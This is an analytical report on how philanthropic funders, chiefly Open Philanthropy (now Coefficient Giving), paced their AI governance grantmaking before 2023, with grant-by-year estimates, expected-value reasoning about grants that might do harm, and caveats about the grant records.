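# How funders have judged the pace of AI governance grantmaking before 2023

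## The funders and their reasons before 2023

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and also the work of studying or influencing them. Some of that work concerns the risk that very capable AI systems could cause, or help people cause, disasters that kill enormous numbers of people or do lasting damage to civilisation. Before 2023 few governments paid much attention to this risk, and a handful of philanthropic funders paid for most of the work on it. The main one was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When governments turned to the subject in 2023, people began to ask whether the funders had moved too slowly, at about the right pace, or in the wrong direction.

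### Who paid

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in 2017, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that the couple decided against hiring their own foundation staff. They worked with GiveWell to set up a separate body whose research and recommendations other donors could also use. Other donors were slow to join in significant numbers. According to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million.

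The organisation started funding work on AI risk in 2015. Its interest was based on a forecast about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, in 2016 it estimated a 10% or greater chance that such AI would arrive within twenty years. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that the organisation also thought philanthropy suited the problem, because companies would advance the technology for profit and governments have little incentive to plan far beyond the next election.

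Two teams came to share this work. One funded technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems safe. The other, under Luke Muehlhauser, funded AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), posted under the forum name lukeprog, Muehlhauser noted that the line between the two was less clear in 2015, when someone else was in charge. Both teams belong to the global catastrophic risks (GCR) portfolio, which also includes biosecurity and grants that bring more people into these fields. Until 2023 the portfolio was called "Longtermism", after the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. AI governance is only one part of the portfolio, so a figure or regret about the whole does not necessarily apply to it.

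The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a far smaller scale. It pooled donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on AI, pandemics and other long-run risks. Asya Bergal, who chaired it from February 2021, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that its managers had other jobs and gave it perhaps three to ten hours a week. The fund gave away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it made 263 grants from 878 applications, worth about $9.1 million in total. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) describes an early round in which an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, and the managers reopened them for two weeks. The fund has since closed and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

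A third source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This "virtual fund" collects applications and organises their assessment, and donors then decide which to fund. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn. By the second half of 2021 it expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million in a single round, with Jed McCaleb as a second donor, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021). Little of the fund's money went to governance. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $84,000 for The Future Society, which works on AI policy, and $115,000 for the Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, compared with $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group.

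The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder backed by the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). About $20 million of that was for AI, a category that combines governance and technical work. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed and the fund's staff resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

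### How a grant came about

Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy only recommends grants. An outside body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, holds the money, carries out legal checks, and formally approves and makes the grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. A grant investigator on staff talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note so that senior colleagues can decide whether the idea deserves more time. The investigation usually takes one to three months, or four to six for a complicated grant, and takes up around twenty hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then writes up the full case, and senior staff decide whether to approve it conditionally. An outside body formally approves the grant and pays it, and the investigator then checks on progress, often every six months.

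The outside body very rarely rejects a grant. Open Philanthropy reported that over 98% of the roughly 200 grants it conditionally approved in 2016 went through, and that grantees had cancelled or postponed the rest. Coefficient Giving now puts the share above 99.5%. These figures exclude ideas that investigators dropped earlier, when most of the choosing happens. Tuna and Moskovitz could still influence decisions informally. Berger wrote in 2024 that they had become more involved again, after some years in which staff had made many decisions alone.

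Before 2023, the judgment of the programme officer, the specialist in charge of an area, usually counted most. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner, who managed the process in its early years, described a "50/40/10 rule" that formalised this. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% at their own discretion, subject to basic checks. If the rule still held in 2020, doubts among senior staff would not have been enough to stop a governance grant that the responsible officer strongly favoured, though the officer's own doubts would have been.

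Other funders chose their grants differently. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers settled their 2019 grants by voting independently and then discussing the results. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, several "recommenders" each estimate how much good additional money would do for every applicant at each level of funding, then revise their estimates after talking to one another. The donor specifies in the same way how much to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money and proposes amounts, which the donor can adjust. The process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is keen on, even if the others are lukewarm. A group with an unusual plan for influencing policy would probably have a better chance of funding there than with a committee that wanted agreement.

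### What happened in 2023, and three questions about it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and over the following year AI risk went from a specialist concern to a matter for heads of government. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funds, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, the White House issued an executive order on AI, and the United States, Britain and Japan set up AI safety institutes. Berger wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy, though the technical progress had not. The surge came at an awkward time for the funders, because the assets available to Open Philanthropy had fallen by roughly half during 2022, the Future Fund had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments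 in its GCR portfolio until early 2023.

People who say that the funders were "too slow" may mean any of three things. The first is that the funders gave out too little money, given what more of it could have achieved. The second is that they employed too few people able to find, assess and start grants, however much money was available. The third is that they funded the wrong kind of capacity. For example, a funder could spend freely and employ plenty of grantmakers but still have paid for research institutes and fellowships when legislatures wanted draft bills and people to argue for them.

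These charges are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them differs. Grant totals are relevant to the complaint about dollars but are little help in judging the other two. A small staff can raise its totals quickly by giving larger sums to groups it already knows, and the organisations that nobody had time to help start don't appear in the record. Even if a funder admits it hired slowly, a larger staff may not have chosen different grantees. The remedies also differ, since giving more money, hiring more staff and changing the mix of grants are separate decisions.

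### The reasoning of December 2020

The fullest account from the time is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post that Muehlhauser wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. It is dated 8 December 2020 in the list in Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts*, so it records what the funder thought two years before ChatGPT.

Muehlhauser opened with a success in nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote the report, and shortly before publication they briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The two senators introduced a bill later that year, which Carter helped to draft, and the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser used the example only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce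 a catastrophic risk, and he warned against treating AI as a new case of loose nuclear weapons. His choice of example still shows that he hoped to fund research that would reach people in power at the right moment.

The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had an advantage in 1991 because nearly everyone agreed on a clearly good aim, reducing the number of unsecured warheads. For AI, Muehlhauser wrote, it was hard to name "intermediate goals" of that kind, meaning achievable changes that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI.

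He gave two examples. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might equally increase it by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might help if economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI would need.

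One difficulty for funders was that an AI governance project might succeed and still make the world worse. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because the value of success could be positive or negative. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants to machine learning researchers for technical safety work, though he thought it arose there too.

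The funder therefore favoured four kinds of work:

- research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could matter on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which intermediate goals would help, for instance at GovAI, a research group then at Oxford;
- research and advocacy for the few goals it had already come to think good, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced system will behave safely, and wider awareness of how hard such assurance is to get;
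- field-building, which covers scholarships, career advice, professional networks and new institutions;
- training and advice for governments and companies, for instance through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington.

Neither field-building nor advice requires the funder to pick a policy in advance, a point Muehlhauser did not spell out. A trained person or a trusted institution can decide later, when more is known, which makes such grants attractive to anyone unsure whether a policy would do good or harm. But somebody still has to decide, perhaps in a hurry, what to ask a government to do, and people trained to study a question may not be best placed to press for an answer.

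### The arithmetic of doing harm

In a footnote Muehlhauser put sign uncertainty into numbers. Take a grant of $1 million that has a 60% chance of achieving nothing much and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

so the funder pays $25,000 for each expected unit. Now take a second grant of the same size. The chance of producing 100 units is still 40%, but there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of no effect. The expected value becomes

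0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units,

or $50,000 a unit. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and it is still only half as good a purchase as the first.

Whether that matters depends on the funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar a funder requires to make a grant. Muehlhauser's example doesn't include a bar. If, for illustration, the funder will pay up to $40,000 a unit, the first grant passes and the second fails. The table varies only the chance of harm and keeps the chance of success at 40%. The rows for a 0% and 20% chance of harm are Muehlhauser's cases.

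| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected units | Cost per unit | Under a bar of $40,000 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 | passes |
| 10% | 30 | about $33,000 | passes |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 | fails |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 | fails |
| 40% | 0 | no finite cost | fails |

At this bar a $1 million grant needs 25 expected units. A grant with no risk of harm would qualify with a 25% chance of success, but one with a 40% chance of success would qualify only if its chance of harm were 15% or less. Open Philanthropy accepts frequent failure in return for occasional large successes, an approach it calls "hits-based giving". Muehlhauser's point was that a funder taking this approach can tolerate wasted money much better than damage.

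The same calculation explains why funders favoured research. If a study could reliably show beforehand whether the second grant would do harm, the funder would decline it when it would, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. The gain is modest on one grant but could be very large across a whole programme of grants towards the same doubtful goal. Real studies are seldom so conclusive, and the example also assumes that the probabilities are known. Nobody in 2020 could say with any confidence whether the chance that tighter regulation would backfire was 10% or 40%, and a grant that clearly passes at 10% is worthless at 40%. Two careful people could therefore use the same formula and disagree completely about what to fund.

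The bar was also unsettled. In global health the funder expressed it as a multiple, traditionally "100x" but "more like" 1,000x by mid-2021. After a further rise, Berger explained that each dollar should do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Grants made for the sake of the long-term future had a different threshold, and Muehlhauser wrote in both 2020 and 2021 that the funder was still working out what it should be. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far below the bar any rejected governance proposal fell. Berger said that GCR opportunities vary widely, with some far above the bar and some far below, so a small change in the bar moves few of them across it. If that was already so in 2020, a slightly lower bar would not have led to much more funding.

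As lukeprog explained, the funder would rather spend money in another field, or save it for better opportunities later, than make grants that fall below its bar. By that rule, a year of low spending on AI governance doesn't mean the funder failed. A critic has to show that it missed good grants, set the bar in the wrong place, or misjudged whether grants would help or harm.

### Strategic clarity

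Open Philanthropy lacked what this literature calls strategic clarity, a settled view of which intermediate goals would make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. This is different from expert consensus. In a 2021 post, Muehlhauser called the lack of strategic clarity a bottleneck, but wrote that Open Philanthropy could put large sums of money behind a goal without experts agreeing on it. He did take their disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard.

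A reader with the username weeatquince objected the next day to Muehlhauser's warning that several people had tried to supply clarity and found it very hard. The reader's impression was that almost no one had tried, having seen very few of the lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and comparisons of strategies that serious attempts would have produced. The objection matters because the funder's caution was reasonable only if clarity was hard to get. If clarity was easy to get but neglected, the funder should have responded to uncertainty about whether its actions would help or harm by commissioning a great deal of such work early on.

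Open Philanthropy did commission some work of this kind. It recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for AI governance projects that it expected might inform its own grantmaking strategy. In late 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. This was the kind of list weeatquince had looked for, but it came seven years after the first grants and weeks before the surge. That timing fits the reader's complaint at least as well as it fits Muehlhauser's warning.

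### What the 2020 post committed the funder to

Muehlhauser's post defends being selective. It includes advocacy among the four kinds of work. Doubt about whether a goal would do more good than harm was often enough for the funder to give it low priority, but Muehlhauser did not rule out every such goal. He expected much of the funded work to deal with immediate, tractable issues, and grantees did not need to care about transformative AI. The post gives no budget or target, and Muehlhauser explained that there was no concrete list of approved goals because the funder's expectations were still changing. He did not say whether spending up to then had been too slow.

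In the footnote listing the grants made so far, he wrote that annual spending fluctuated greatly, depending on how much staff time the funder could devote to the area and "especially" on which opportunities happened to be available and discovered in a given year.

That remark suggests that strategic doubt was not the only thing holding the money back. In a retrospective essay that the funder's newsletter highlighted in November 2025, Berger and Oehlsen quote the 2020 questions about regulation and acceleration. They give uncertainty as the reason the funder concentrated on academic research, policy institutions and training, and they do not mention staff time. Their account is compatible with the footnote, because they were explaining the kind of work funded and the footnote was explaining the yearly totals. But their essay leaves out that by 2020 the programme's own head already counted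 staff time among the limits on spending. The footnote's two limits, staff time and available opportunities, are also connected, because finding opportunities takes time.

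## What the grant records show, 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's grants database doesn't show yearly totals for AI governance, because it puts governance and technical safety under a single heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and lists some grants that helped governance under other headings. The best starting point is a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 post, where Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. For each grant, he estimated whether over 90%, between 35% and 90%, or under 35% of the money served that purpose.

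### Turning the guesses into ranges

Muehlhauser wrote that these shares were "just guesses", that he had picked the cut-offs for convenience, and that the estimates were not officially used in budgeting. But he ran the programme, and his guesses are enough to set a lowest and highest plausible contribution to governance for each grant. The range is 90–100% of the grant's value for grants in the over-90% category, 35–90% for the middle category, and 0–35% for the under-35% category.

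The 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory, makes the biggest difference. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years. Muehlhauser put the grant in the 35–90% class, because it supported both governance and technical work. The arithmetic is

low: 0.35 × $30 million = $10.5 million
high: 0.90 × $30 million = $27 million.

The two differ by $16.5 million, which is probably more than all the other grants on his list up to 2018 contributed to governance.

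Muehlhauser's list stops in 2020. The estimates below for later years keep his three classes. A grantee he had already classified stays in its class, and a new grantee is classified by the title of its grant. This works best for 2022. An early copy of the database has 47 grants for that year under the AI heading, worth $72.3 million. Nine have titles plainly about governance or policy, or go to a grantee whose earlier grant Muehlhauser put in the over-90% class. Three pay for research on trends in AI, at AI Impacts, Epoch and a smaller project, and go in the 35–90% class because AI Impacts was there in 2020. Another seven could have helped governance a little, the largest being $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety. Two more, outside the AI heading, went to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose grants Muehlhauser always put in the under-35% class. The remaining 28 grants under the AI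 heading are for technical work or for training technical researchers.

| Class, 2022 | Grants | Total ($ million) | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% governance | 9 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
| 35–90% | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Under 35% | 9 | 10.1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| All | 21 | 36.9 | 22.8 | 30.1 |

The range is fairly narrow because most of the money went to grants with clear titles. It would widen slightly if the rule included BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, because 35% of its $2 million grant would add $0.7 million to the high estimate.

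The largest grant is also the hardest to classify. MIT received $13.3 million for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", which is over half of the money in the over-90% class. The table puts it there because Muehlhauser had put a 2020 grant to MIT in that class, but someone else could reasonably call the work forecasting. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* probably did. It sorted the same database into "policy" and "non-policy" grants, mostly by title, and counted $62.1 million of non-policy money in 2022 even after leaving out evaluations. The rule used here leaves only about $48 million outside the over-90% class. The difference is close to the size of the MIT grant, and a later upward revision of one technical grant accounts for some of the rest.

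### Totals by year

The table below applies the rule to every year. The grant counts for 2015 to 2020 are Muehlhauser's.

| Year | Grants: over 90% / 35–90% / under 35% | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | under 1 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | 1 / 2 / 1 | under 1 | under 1 | none of any size |
| 2017 | 3 / 1 / 2 | about 12 | about 30 | OpenAI, $30 million |
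| 2018 | 3 / 1 / 3 | about 1 | under 10 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2019 | 1 / 0 / 1 | about 50 | about 57 | CSET, $55 million |
| 2020 | 14 / 0 / 3 | about 2 | about 5 | 80,000 Hours, $2.9 million |
| 2021 | at least 6 / – / – | about 45 | 50 or more | CSET, about $47 million in two grants |
| 2022 | 9 / 3 / 9 | 23 | 30 | MIT, $13.3 million |
| 2023 | at least 1 / – / – | 2.7 (a floor) | no estimate | GovAI, $3 million |

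The rows for 2017, 2019 and 2021 are more reliable than those for 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2020. They depend on a few very large grants of known size, so the smaller grants barely affect them. The other four are accurate to within about a million dollars at best. The high figure for 2018 is imprecise because of a large renewal for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on many catastrophic risks, with governance a small part of its work.

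The 2021 row consists of two grants to CSET and four much smaller ones. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 for GovAI in December. Its *Georgetown University policy fellowship 2021* lists $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $101,187 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study the risks of militarised AI, and $78,000 for Stanford's AI Index. A fuller count would probably raise the total slightly.

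The 2023 row contains a single grant and isn't an estimate of the year's total, which is certainly higher. Published analyses of 2023 give figures for technical work or for AI safety as a whole, but not for governance alone.

The funder's governance commitments varied widely from year to year. It committed roughly $50 million in 2019, perhaps a tenth of that or less in 2020, and $45 million or more in 2021. These swings reflect the timing of a few large decisions, so a single year is poor evidence for either a critic who cites 2020 as neglect or a defender who cites 2019 or 2021 as ambition.

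### What the largest grants hide

Between 2015 and 2021, OpenAI and CSET received roughly nine-tenths of the governance money, on either the low or the high estimate. CSET received about $102 million: a five-year award of $55 million in 2019, then $8 million and about $39 million in 2021.

Most of Open Philanthropy's AI giving is lopsided in this way. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million. A reader's question about *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis from 2022, led its author to find that the grant sizes did not fit a bell curve but their logarithms fit one fairly well. With a distribution like that, a year's total depends mostly on whether it includes one or two of the rare huge grants.

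The same analysis fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for all AI grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars, but explained only about 40% of the variation between years. With seven data points, a trend that loose could be due to chance. If there were no real trend, the probability of a slope at least that steep (the p-value) would be 0.11.

Leaving out OpenAI and CSET gives a clearer picture of the ordinary work of the governance programme:

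- under $1 million in 2016;
- two or three million in 2017;
- somewhere between one and ten million in 2018, depending on how much of the Oxford renewal counts;
- under $2 million in 2019;
- two to five million in 2020;
- about $3 million in 2021;
- $23 million to $30 million in 2022, or $11 million to $17 million without the MIT grant.

Apart from two grantees, governance funding stayed at a few million dollars a year until 2021 and then rose several-fold. Of the $24.4 million in clear governance grants in 2022, all but about $0.3 million has an award date of July or earlier, months before ChatGPT was released, so Open Philanthropy was already increasing its funding when the public became interested. But the increase was less than a year old by then, and a think tank that received its first large grant in July 2022 had little time to hire anyone before the hearings and summits of 2023.

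The years rank differently by number of grants than by dollars. Seventeen of the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list date from 2020, one of the lower years by dollars, and only two date from 2019. The 2020 grants included $450,000 to GovAI, an amount that Open Philanthropy says a committee set by pooling its members' judgments. Because someone had to investigate each grant whatever its size, dollar totals are a poor guide to how hard the staff were working.

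### Governance beside technical safety

A comparison with technical safety also turns on the two big grantees. The published results of the 2022 statistical analysis imply that Open Philanthropy's AI grants averaged about $31 million a year between 2015 and 2021. That makes some $215 million over seven years. (The author's forecast for 2025 was $105 million, which is about $96 million in 2020 dollars. Taking off seven years of growth at $9.3 million a year gives about $31 million for 2018, the middle year, where a fitted line always passes through the average.)

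On the estimates above, governance received between half and two-thirds of that $215 million. The claim that the funder preferred technical research to governance before 2022 is therefore wrong in terms of total dollars. But OpenAI and CSET together received about $132 million, and technical safety received at least three times as much as governance from the remaining $84 million or so. Technical researchers in those years had a much wider choice of grants than people who wanted to found policy groups. In February 2020, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical group, received $6,243,750, according to Good Ventures. That was probably more than the governance share of all 17 grants on Muehlhauser's list for that year.

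In 2022, the 28 technical grants totaled $39.6 million and the nine clear governance grants totaled $24.4 million. Counting the MIT grant as technical instead of governance would raise the ratio from about 1.6 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1, so the size of the gap again depends on how one grant is classified.

For 2023, *Brief analysis* counted $43.4 million in grants outside policy and evaluations, down 30% from the year before. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives about $46 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year. If both counts used the same records, only $2.6 million would be left for policy and evaluations together, but the GovAI grant alone now stands at $3 million. The two counts must use different copies of the database or different definitions, so subtracting one published figure from another can't give a governance total for 2023.

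### The Future Fund and the pause

The FTX Future Fund was a large funder alongside Open Philanthropy for most of 2022. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The estimate excludes grants dated after 1 August because many grantees had to return money they had received shortly before the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy committed $72 million under its AI heading over the whole year, so the Future Fund was giving to AI at almost the same rate while it was operating.

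How much of the $32 million went to governance is unclear. If the Future Fund divided its money as Open Philanthropy did that year, with about a third going to clear governance grants, the figure would be around $11 million. This is only an illustration, since nothing shows that the two funders had similar preferences. It suggests that the new fund could have added a third or more to governance funding in 2022, and that a governance group seeking a grant had two possible large funders in the summer and one by the end of November.

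The collapse also changed how Open Philanthropy valued its own money. Staff had been predicting that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Berger called that forecast very wrong in hindsight. When the fund disappeared, staff cut their estimate of all future philanthropic money to reduce these risks by more than half.

When it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the returns to funding a field are logarithmic. If a total of F dollars does k × ln(F) good, where k is a constant, then one more dollar does k/F good, so halving F doubles the value of the next dollar. On this assumption, the end of the Future Fund more than doubled the value of each remaining dollar, and Berger gave this as one reason for shifting money towards catastrophic risks.

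The same formula also applies to 2022. For most of that year, staff believed that F would be enormous, so they undervalued an extra dollar for the field. Berger wrote that FTX's large commitments had made resources appear more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. Governance grants therefore jumped that year when the bar was unusually low. The jump may partly reflect a better supply of governance projects and partly a forecast that turned out to be false, but the grant records don't show how much each contributed.

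In November 2022 the funder announced a pause on most new commitments in its GCR portfolio, which it still called "longtermist". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, gave the reasons in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). There were more projects to choose between, the shares that supplied most of the money had fallen, and spending had been speeding up, so the funding bar would have to rise. During the pause, staff could still make urgent grants that looked well above any likely new bar, especially small ones.

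Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, about a month after it had stopped applying. By then staff had sorted past grants into tiers, worked out which they would have funded at different budget levels, and set a new funding bar largely by intuition. About 55% of the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months would have met it. Nobody has published the share for governance grants alone.

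A pause of six or seven weeks is barely visible in the records. Grants under the AI heading total $10.9 million for November 2022 and $1.3 million for December. Only one clear governance grant falls in either month, $239,061 for the Georgetown fellowship. Award dates can trail decisions by weeks, however, so chance and the holidays may explain the December drop as much as the pause does. The higher bar probably mattered more, because it remained after the pause ended. Berger reported in March 2024 that giving for catastrophic risks had not yet grown much, and that the expansion in 2023 had been more in staff than in grants.

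Open Philanthropy also took on some of the Future Fund's obligations. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) mentions a programme open to grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse. Part of the money committed afterwards therefore replaced lost funding rather than enlarging the field, but a yearly total for Open Philanthropy alone would count it as growth.

### What the other funders gave

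The other funders' published yearly figures cover AI safety as a whole. The table shows them beside the comparable figures for Open Philanthropy.

| AI safety giving ($ million) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 72 | 46 | 63.6 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 (to August) | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no separate figure | 4.3 | 4 |

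The $7 million figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from an older version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which also gave $13 million for the fund's first round of 2023. The fund's total for all of 2023 was $30 million, more than four times its 2022 total, and the recipients included GovAI. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, evidently increased his giving quickly in a year when Open Philanthropy's stayed flat or fell. His fund was much smaller than Open Philanthropy, though, and the estimate for 2024 is less than half the estimate for 2023.

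Adding the rows together would count some dollars twice, because Open Philanthropy also funded other grantmakers' programmes. It supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023. It also paid for a quarter of a $20 million safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation, a government agency.

New funders appeared after the collapse, but they were too small to replace the Future Fund. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five grantmaking bodies started since the beginning of 2023. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, across all their causes. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which pools the records of several funders in the effective altruism movement, found that total giving had been falling since 2022. Later data changed some of its conclusions,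 so the trend is less certain for any one cause than for the total.

### How far to trust the records

The database records when grants were committed, but the money can take years to spend. GovAI's $2.5 million grant from December 2021 was for two years, so the 2021 total includes money that paid salaries in 2023. This difference in timing is far larger for the biggest grants. If OpenAI spent its $30 million evenly, $3.5 million to $9 million of it went to governance in each of the three years from 2017. CSET's first grant averages $11 million a year over five years. Spreading the CSET grant alone across those years raises the 2020 total from $2 million to $5 million up to $13 million to $16 million, and the apparent collapse that year mostly disappears.

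Spreading each grant over the years it funds gives a better measure of how much policy work was going on when governments began to ask for advice. Dates of commitment are better for judging the funder's decisions, because in 2020 the staff could see that CSET had years of money ahead of it and had less reason to look for another grant of that size to make.

Recorded amounts also change after a grant is made. The May 2023 grant to GovAI appeared as $1.5 million on a page that Open Philanthropy updated in March 2024. After another update in July 2024, Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* gives $3 million, all of it still dated 2023. A set of technical grants from April 2022 similarly went from $14.5 million in the early copy to $16.6 million in a later version of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Data downloaded today therefore shows somewhat higher past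 giving than data downloaded at the time.

Focus-area labels are unreliable too. According to the 2022 statistical analysis, only three grants had the AI heading in the downloadable file, compared with 107 on the website. Course grants to the universities of Illinois and Michigan appeared under effective altruism in the early copy, and the Illinois grant has since moved to AI. Totals based on headings alone will therefore change slightly each time the funder revises its categories.

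The database mostly leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this is meant to keep Open Philanthropy from taking undue credit for those grants, and that these donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. The omission probably matters little for the years before 2023, because few other donors had joined by then. It makes the totals for recent years too low, and it will matter more as those donors give more.

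The four published figures for 2024 show how much these differences in scope matter. *Brief analysis* found $28 million for technical safety in the database partway through the year. Berger put the year's commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives $63.6 million for AI safety. The organisation itself now reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building combined. These figures needn't contradict one another, because each covers something different. But comparing the lowest figure for one year with the highest for the next could suggest a sixfold rise that never happened.

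### The scale of giving now

The sums before 2023 were small compared with recent ones. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025 and nearly five times what it committed under the AI heading in 2022. Earlier forecasts for 2025 were far too low. The 2022 analysis had extended its straight-line trend to $105 million, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected about $70 million.

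AI's share of total giving has also grown. In 2022, the AI heading made up about 11% of the more than $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, so AI will account for about half. The 2022 figure leaves out general field-building, which the newer totals include.

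Other funders are also giving more. *AI safety funder bulletin* expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, not $351 million, because it counts a different set of grants, the public ones from two of the organisation's funds.

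None of these totals separates out governance. Coefficient Giving says its total covers technical safety, security and field-building, although it also welcomes a new head of AI policy work in Washington in the same announcement. One grant gives some idea of the change. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology. Counting 35% to 90% of that as governance, the range used for Epoch above, gives $24 million to $61 million. The low end is about what Open Philanthropy committed to the whole field in 2022.

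## Judgments in Open Philanthropy's published reviews

Open Philanthropy's leaders have mostly given their views of its past work in the reviews it publishes every spring, which Coefficient Giving lists back to March 2017. Holden Karnofsky wrote the first five alone and the sixth, in May 2022, with Alexander Berger, who has written all of them since. Almost every admission of slowness in the reviews is therefore Berger's. He became co-chief executive in 2021, but until July 2023 he oversaw global health and wellbeing, which was separate from the AI work, so his judgments of the earlier AI work are partly judgments of colleagues.

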